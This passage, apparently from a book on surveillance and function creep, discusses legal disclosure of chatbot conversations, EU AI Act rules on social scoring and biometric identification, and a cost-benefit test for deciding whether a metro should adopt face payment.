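Police requests for user data were still rare in the first years of chatbots. OpenAI counted 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, and its policy is to hand over the content of conversations only with a warrant or equivalent. In October 2025 *Forbes* described the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. Investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. The same month, federal prosecutors cited a suspect's ChatGPT history when they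 charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

Both are serious crimes, and a search for one suspect's prompts under a judge's warrant is much narrower than most searches of Flock's cameras. But it is still a second use of a record kept for convenience. Lawyers had expected something like this, since police have long obtained emails and web searches the same way.

In February 2026 a federal judge in New York also limited what suspects can keep private, ruling that a man accused of fraud could not withhold documents about his defence that he had written with Claude. The judge reasoned that a chatbot is not a lawyer and that Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data. The ruling probably poses the greatest risk to people who ask a chatbot about a criminal charge because they cannot afford a lawyer.

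The largest disclosure order so far came from a copyright case rather than a police investigation. In May 2025 a judge hearing the case, brought against OpenAI by the *New York Times* and other newspapers, told the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. That order lasted until September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The newspapers wanted to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles, not to identify its users.

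For several months, OpenAI kept conversations that its users believed were gone, and a detective with a warrant might have been able to obtain them. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but a court can override that promise. The court order did not affect some business customers, because OpenAI had agreed not to store their prompts or answers.

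## What should be checked before an AI system is deployed?

The business customers who were not covered by that court order had settled what OpenAI could store before they started using its models. Such terms are much easier to get while a vendor still wants the contract than after an organisation depends on the product. Deployment gating is meant to settle such questions before a system is deployed.

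AI developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, and EU law sorts AI systems mainly by what their makers say they are for. Neither check is very good at catching a harmless system that its owner could later use for something else.

### Developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Before a release, the developer tests whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If the model crosses a set threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold it back. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself.

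In the EU, these frameworks also have a legal role. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation. They must also name the people responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

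These tests measure how dangerous the model itself is. Summarising a stranger's posts is not a dangerous ability, and any useful model has it, so the model that could read 10,000 people's posts for $300 would pass. The harm would come from the agency's files and the officers it sent out. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the model does the same work for a librarian as for a secret policeman. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could study mass surveillance under the code. But it would do so before release, and thousands of organisations connect the model to their own files afterwards.

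The division of responsibilities is still worth copying. In Zhengzhou, Feng Xianbin helped decide to turn depositors' health codes red and also had authority over the people who managed the codes. An agency makes that kind of abuse harder when the people responsible for a risk and the people who check how it is managed are in different chains of command.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(c) forbids social scoring, rating people over time on their behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A bank may still score borrowers on their repayments. A city that moved people down the housing list because of their online posts would probably break the rule. The condition about unrelated settings restricts the use of scores much as purpose limitation restricts the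 use of data.

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act bans police from using faces or other bodily features to identify people in real time in places open to the public. It has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Police may still use face recognition on recordings, under lighter rules. The Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.

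High-risk systems are not banned, but their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, in areas such as biometrics, welfare and policing. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider, usually the maker, states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

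Providers have some control over how the law treats their products, and the European Commission has tried to limit that control. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a provider that markets a general-purpose system for almost anything as intending high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently rules them out. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

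The Act's most direct provision against function creep is Article 25(1)(c), under which anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. A police force that turned a shop's customer-counting software into a tool for identifying suspects would have to meet the same duties as a manufacturer of such a tool. In the earlier cost rule, these duties raise r, the cost of adapting a system to a second use.

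The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027.

| Rule | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 5(1)(c) | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on most live face identification by police | 5(1)(h) | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | 2 December 2026 |
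| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 6(2) | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider's duties for anyone who turns a system to one of those uses | 25(1)(c) | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 6(1) | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 111(2) | 2 August 2030 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

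The delay favours systems that are already installed. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. A city that expects to want face recognition therefore has a reason to choose a model that is on the market before the deadline.

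The amendments also changed the original provider's duties under Article 25. The provider must give whoever repurposes its system technical documents, a list of known failures and access for testing, and can now be fined for failing to do so. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to help. This exemption makes repurposing a little harder, since the police force would have to work out the software for itself. It also lets a vendor avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the manual, even if it expects customers to ignore the restriction.

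### How the Act treats a ticket gate

A test of an AI system's intended purpose can miss other ways the system could be used, as with a metro that lets passengers pay with their faces. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) use nearly the same example. Station ceiling cameras that identify people for surveillance count as "remote" identification, which is high-risk, because those people do nothing to take part, but a biometric metro ticket does not count because the passenger walks up to the sensor on purpose.

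The distinction makes sense for the first use, since passengers who have signed up know that the ticket gate is identifying them. But the gate may be better equipped than the ceiling camera to stop a particular person, because it has a camera at face height, matching software and a barrier that can stay shut.

It is also unclear how the Act would treat the obvious second use, checking passengers' faces against a police list. Under the draft, an automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport picture is not remote identification, but it is if the gate also compares the face with a criminal database. In another example, visitors to a fenced-off city square look into a scanner that checks them against a list of terrorism suspects. The draft does not count this as remote because the visitors are actively involved.

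These two examples are hard to reconcile, because the traveller and the visitor both look into a camera on purpose. The difference may be that a notice tells the visitors about the check. If so, a metro that checks travellers against a police list might avoid both the ban and the high-risk biometric class by putting up a sign.

Tracking falls outside this class altogether only if it uses no biometric data, which includes a person's face, voice and way of walking. The draft's examples of such tracking are following a car by its number plate and tracing a suspect by where they used a transport ticket. London's charging cameras and most of Flock's plate searches would therefore not count as biometric identification, though other parts of the list might apply to how police use the results.

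The Commission recognizes the danger that a provider will split a system into parts that look harmless separately. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission would assess linked AI components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision. This would cover a ticket gate sold with a separate matching service for the police, but not a gate that somebody could connect to such a service three years later.

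CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a Brussels think tank report, advises operators to anticipate changes that would move a system into a higher risk class. But the strictest duties begin only when the purpose changes. By then the passengers have enrolled and the city has paid for the gates, so the building cost, F, no longer protects anyone. Data protection law requires a European metro to assess the privacy risks of face payment before introducing it. However, London's assessments show how easily an operator can examine the planned use carefully and leave the next use to a later assessment.

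One of the new bans comes closer to testing installed capability. From December 2026, a company may not sell an AI system if sexual images of real people made without their consent are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Even if the system is not intended to make such images, it is enough that users can produce them without significant technical modification, which is much the same as r being low.

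Legislators could write a similar rule for systems that identify people and can deny them access. The rule would be harder to apply, because almost everyone recognises an image of this kind as misuse, while a police search may be lawful and even popular.

### Volokh's questions, and three more

Volokh suggests that anyone deciding on a government measure should ask what information, tools, experience and legal power it would give the government, and which later measures each of these would make cheaper or easier. He cites a warning from the National Lawyers Guild in 1942, when Congress was considering having employers withhold income tax from wages. The Guild argued that legislators tend to extend taxes that are easy to collect, and it feared that withholding, a convenience for the Treasury, would become a way to tax poorer people more heavily.

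Volokh wrote his questions for voters and legislators, but a transport authority or a company's board can use them too. The cases in earlier chapters suggest adding three more: who controls access, what people lose if the system refuses them, and whether the owner can remove it. A metro considering face payment might answer them like this.

| Question | Face payment in a metro |
|---|---|
| What information would it provide? | Faces linked to names and bank cards, and a log of journeys. Finding out where a named person travels would take one search. |
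| What tools? | Cameras, matching software and gates that can stay shut. Stopping people on a list would mostly take a software change. |
| What experience? | Staff would learn how often the software confuses two faces in a crowd, so a police version would look less risky. |
| What legal power? | Perhaps none, but existing police powers to demand records might cover the new ones, as they did in Singapore. |
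| Who controls access? | Whoever can search the log or add a face to a list. The danger is greater if the same person is responsible for public order. |
| What would a refused passenger lose? | A few seconds if cash and ordinary cards still work, but possibly a job if the face gate is the only way in. |
| Can the metro remove it? | Easily while the card readers are still there. Much less easily once they have gone. |

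The answers depend on the system's design as well as its purpose. The Commission's draft describes face checks in which the reference picture stays on the person's own phone or passport. A metro could do this by having the passenger's phone send the picture to the gate, which would use it for a single comparison and then delete it. The metro would have no collection of faces for the police to search. It would still have cameras and gates, so the design would protect passengers' information much more than it would limit what the equipment could do.

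### A worked example

These questions help identify the risks, but the metro still needs to weigh those risks against the benefit. A rough calculation helps. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose the metro has two million regular passengers, and the time they save with face payment is worth £5m a year, or £2.50 each. Over ten years that comes to £50m. Suppose also that a coercive use, such as identifying and detaining people on their way to protests, would do £2bn of harm. That would be the total if it lasted five years and did the equivalent of £200 of harm a year per passenger, though in practice most of the harm would fall on far fewer people. Face payment is worth having if

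B > Δp × H

where B is the benefit, H is the harm, and Δp is the probability of coercive use that the deployment adds. The break-even value of Δp is £50m divided by £2bn, or 2.5 percent. If face payment raises the chance of coercive use by more than that, the metro should not install it.

But the metro has other ways to speed up its gates. Suppose a prepaid card that anyone can buy with cash would give passengers £4m of the £5m yearly benefit. Face payment would then add only £1m a year, or £10m over ten years, and break-even would fall to 0.5 percent. The metro would be risking the same harm for an extra benefit of 50p per passenger a year.

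Volokh similarly argues that because gun registers seem to do little to reduce crime, gun owners could reasonably oppose them over even a small chance of confiscation. A modest benefit can justify only a modest risk, and comparing a proposal with doing nothing, rather than with the next best option, usually makes its benefit look larger than it is.

### Only the added probability counts

The police might use face recognition against passengers even if nobody could pay that way. Suppose this would do £2bn of harm, and the chance of it over ten years is 10 percent with the plain card and 11 percent with face payment. Face payment then adds £20m of expected harm. An opponent might blame it for the full £220m, but £200m of that would exist with the card too. The added £20m is less than face payment's £50m benefit over having neither system, but twice its £10m benefit over the card, so the metro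 should choose the card.

Supporters can make the opposite mistake by arguing that face payment adds nothing because the police could always install their own cameras. That would be true if the police were certain to do so, but a 10 percent chance leaves plenty of room for an increase. The supporters' argument fits Moscow better, because the police there already had face recognition. In Zhengzhou, officials had only days to act, so the health code probably added a great deal.

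A deployment can also make a coercive use more harmful without making it more likely. If the chance stayed at 10 percent but the link to bank details raised the harm from £2bn to £2.2bn, the expected harm would again rise by £20m. The full calculation is therefore the probability times the harm with the system, minus the same product without it. Timing also matters, because a government that gets a tool five years sooner can use it for five more years.

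### Could the test block almost anything?

Someone who dislikes a proposal can always imagine a worse harm. If they put the harm at £2 trillion instead of £2bn, the break-even probability for the £50m benefit falls to 0.0025 percent, and hardly any deployment could be shown to be that safe.

The best protection against rejecting harmless systems is to require objectors to name the mechanism by which a system could be used for policing or control, which any sound slippery-slope argument needs. A program that schedules repairs to metro escalators holds no identifiers and cannot refuse anyone, so it would pass no matter how repressive a future government might be. A camera that counts passengers but cannot keep or send pictures would also pass.

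The calculation can also be too permissive. If a system were worth £500m a year, its £5bn benefit over ten years would outweigh a £2bn harm that was certain to happen. The totals don't show that millions of people would gain a little while a few lost their liberty. This is a good reason to keep outright bans like those in Article 5 alongside the test.

### The probabilities are guesses

There is no reliable base rate for coercive use, so nobody can say whether face payment adds a 0.3 percent or a 3 percent chance of it. The metro only needs to judge whether the added probability is above or below break-even, which is often easier than finding an exact figure. Break-even here is 2.5 percent, so if officials think anything from 3 to 10 percent is plausible, the proposal fails wherever in that range the true figure lies.

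The size of the harm is just as uncertain. With a benefit of £50m, the break-even probability is 10 percent if the harm is £500m and about 0.6 percent if it is £8bn. When reasonable estimates fall on both sides of break-even, officials shouldn't pretend that the calculation settles the matter. They can still use it to find cheap changes, such as keeping the card readers, that would move the estimate clearly to one side.

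The case for a deployment can depend on guesswork as much as the case against it. San Diego's council approved its streetlights on a forecast that energy savings would pay for them, and the forecast was badly wrong. If a council writes down its estimates of both the benefits and the risks, a later council can check them. Leaving out a risk because it is hard to estimate treats its probability as zero, which is usually a worse guess than a rough estimate.

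### Rivals will deploy anyway

A vendor can argue that if it refuses to sell the gates, a competitor will. This argument is about how much risk the vendor's own sale adds, and it is sometimes right. Suppose a vendor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that somebody else would supply the same system on the same terms. If the gates add one percentage point of risk in total, the vendor's sale adds only a fifth of that, or 0.2 points. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within about a day.

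The argument is much weaker for the metro, because no rival can install gates in its stations. If the metro refuses, its stations won't have face payment. A city might still argue that other cities are getting ahead, but that concerns the size of the benefit, which the £5m already covers.

Each of five vendors may conclude that its own sale makes almost no difference, and the gates are installed regardless. A vendor's refusal does the most good when it delays the sale, makes the substitute worse or draws attention to the contract. Otherwise, the decision has to come from the buyer or from a law that binds every seller. The US government's draft contract clause would instead have forbidden vendors to refuse any lawful use.

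### Refusal, conditions and expiry dates

The metro could adopt a restricted version of the vendor's face payment system. It could store pictures on passengers' phones, delete journey records within days, keep the card readers, publish every police request, and require a vote by elected councillors before the system is used for any other purpose. Suppose these conditions cost £2m over ten years and cut the added probability from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Each option can then be compared with the plain card.

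| Choice | Gain over the card | Added probability | Added expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and keep the card | £0 | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| Approve for ten years, no conditions | £10m | 1% | £20m | −£10m |
| Approve for ten years, with conditions | £8m | 0.2% | £4m | +£4m |
| Approve for three years, no conditions, then remove | £3m | 0.3% | £6m | −£3m |

Refusing to install the gates is the most dependable choice, because nobody can then misuse them. Passengers would also lose little, since the card already gives them most of the benefit. Refusal would be a much worse choice for a contact-tracing app such as SafeWA or TraceTogether during an epidemic, when the intended use may save lives and the next best option is much slower.

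Conditional approval is the best option in this example only if the conditions work as assumed. If they cut the added probability only to 0.5 percent, the expected harm would be £10m and the metro would do better to refuse. The metro should therefore check how someone could get round each condition. Not storing journeys is a stronger safeguard than promising not to search them, because a single decision could break the promise, whereas journeys that were never stored can't be searched.

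Ending a scheme after three years cuts its benefit and its risk by about the same proportion, so an expiry date makes a bad deployment smaller but does not make it worthwhile. The main argument for a time limit is that officials can learn something before they renew, but they learn very little about a rare abuse from a trial in which it does not occur. If the chance of coercive use in three years is 0.3 percent, the trial would pass without incident 99.7 percent of the time, even though the scheme was never worth the risk.

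By the third year of a trial, passengers are also used to the gates, and staff have the kind of experience that Volokh warns makes the next step look safer. A review is more useful if it covers early signs, such as how often the police have asked for data, whether anyone has proposed a new use, and how many card readers still work.

The gates should also switch off unless the council votes to keep them, so that supporters have to make their case again. Otherwise, supporters can keep the gates on just by delaying the vote. The original contract should require the supplier to remove the gates at its own expense if the council does not renew, since gates left standing are easy to switch back on.
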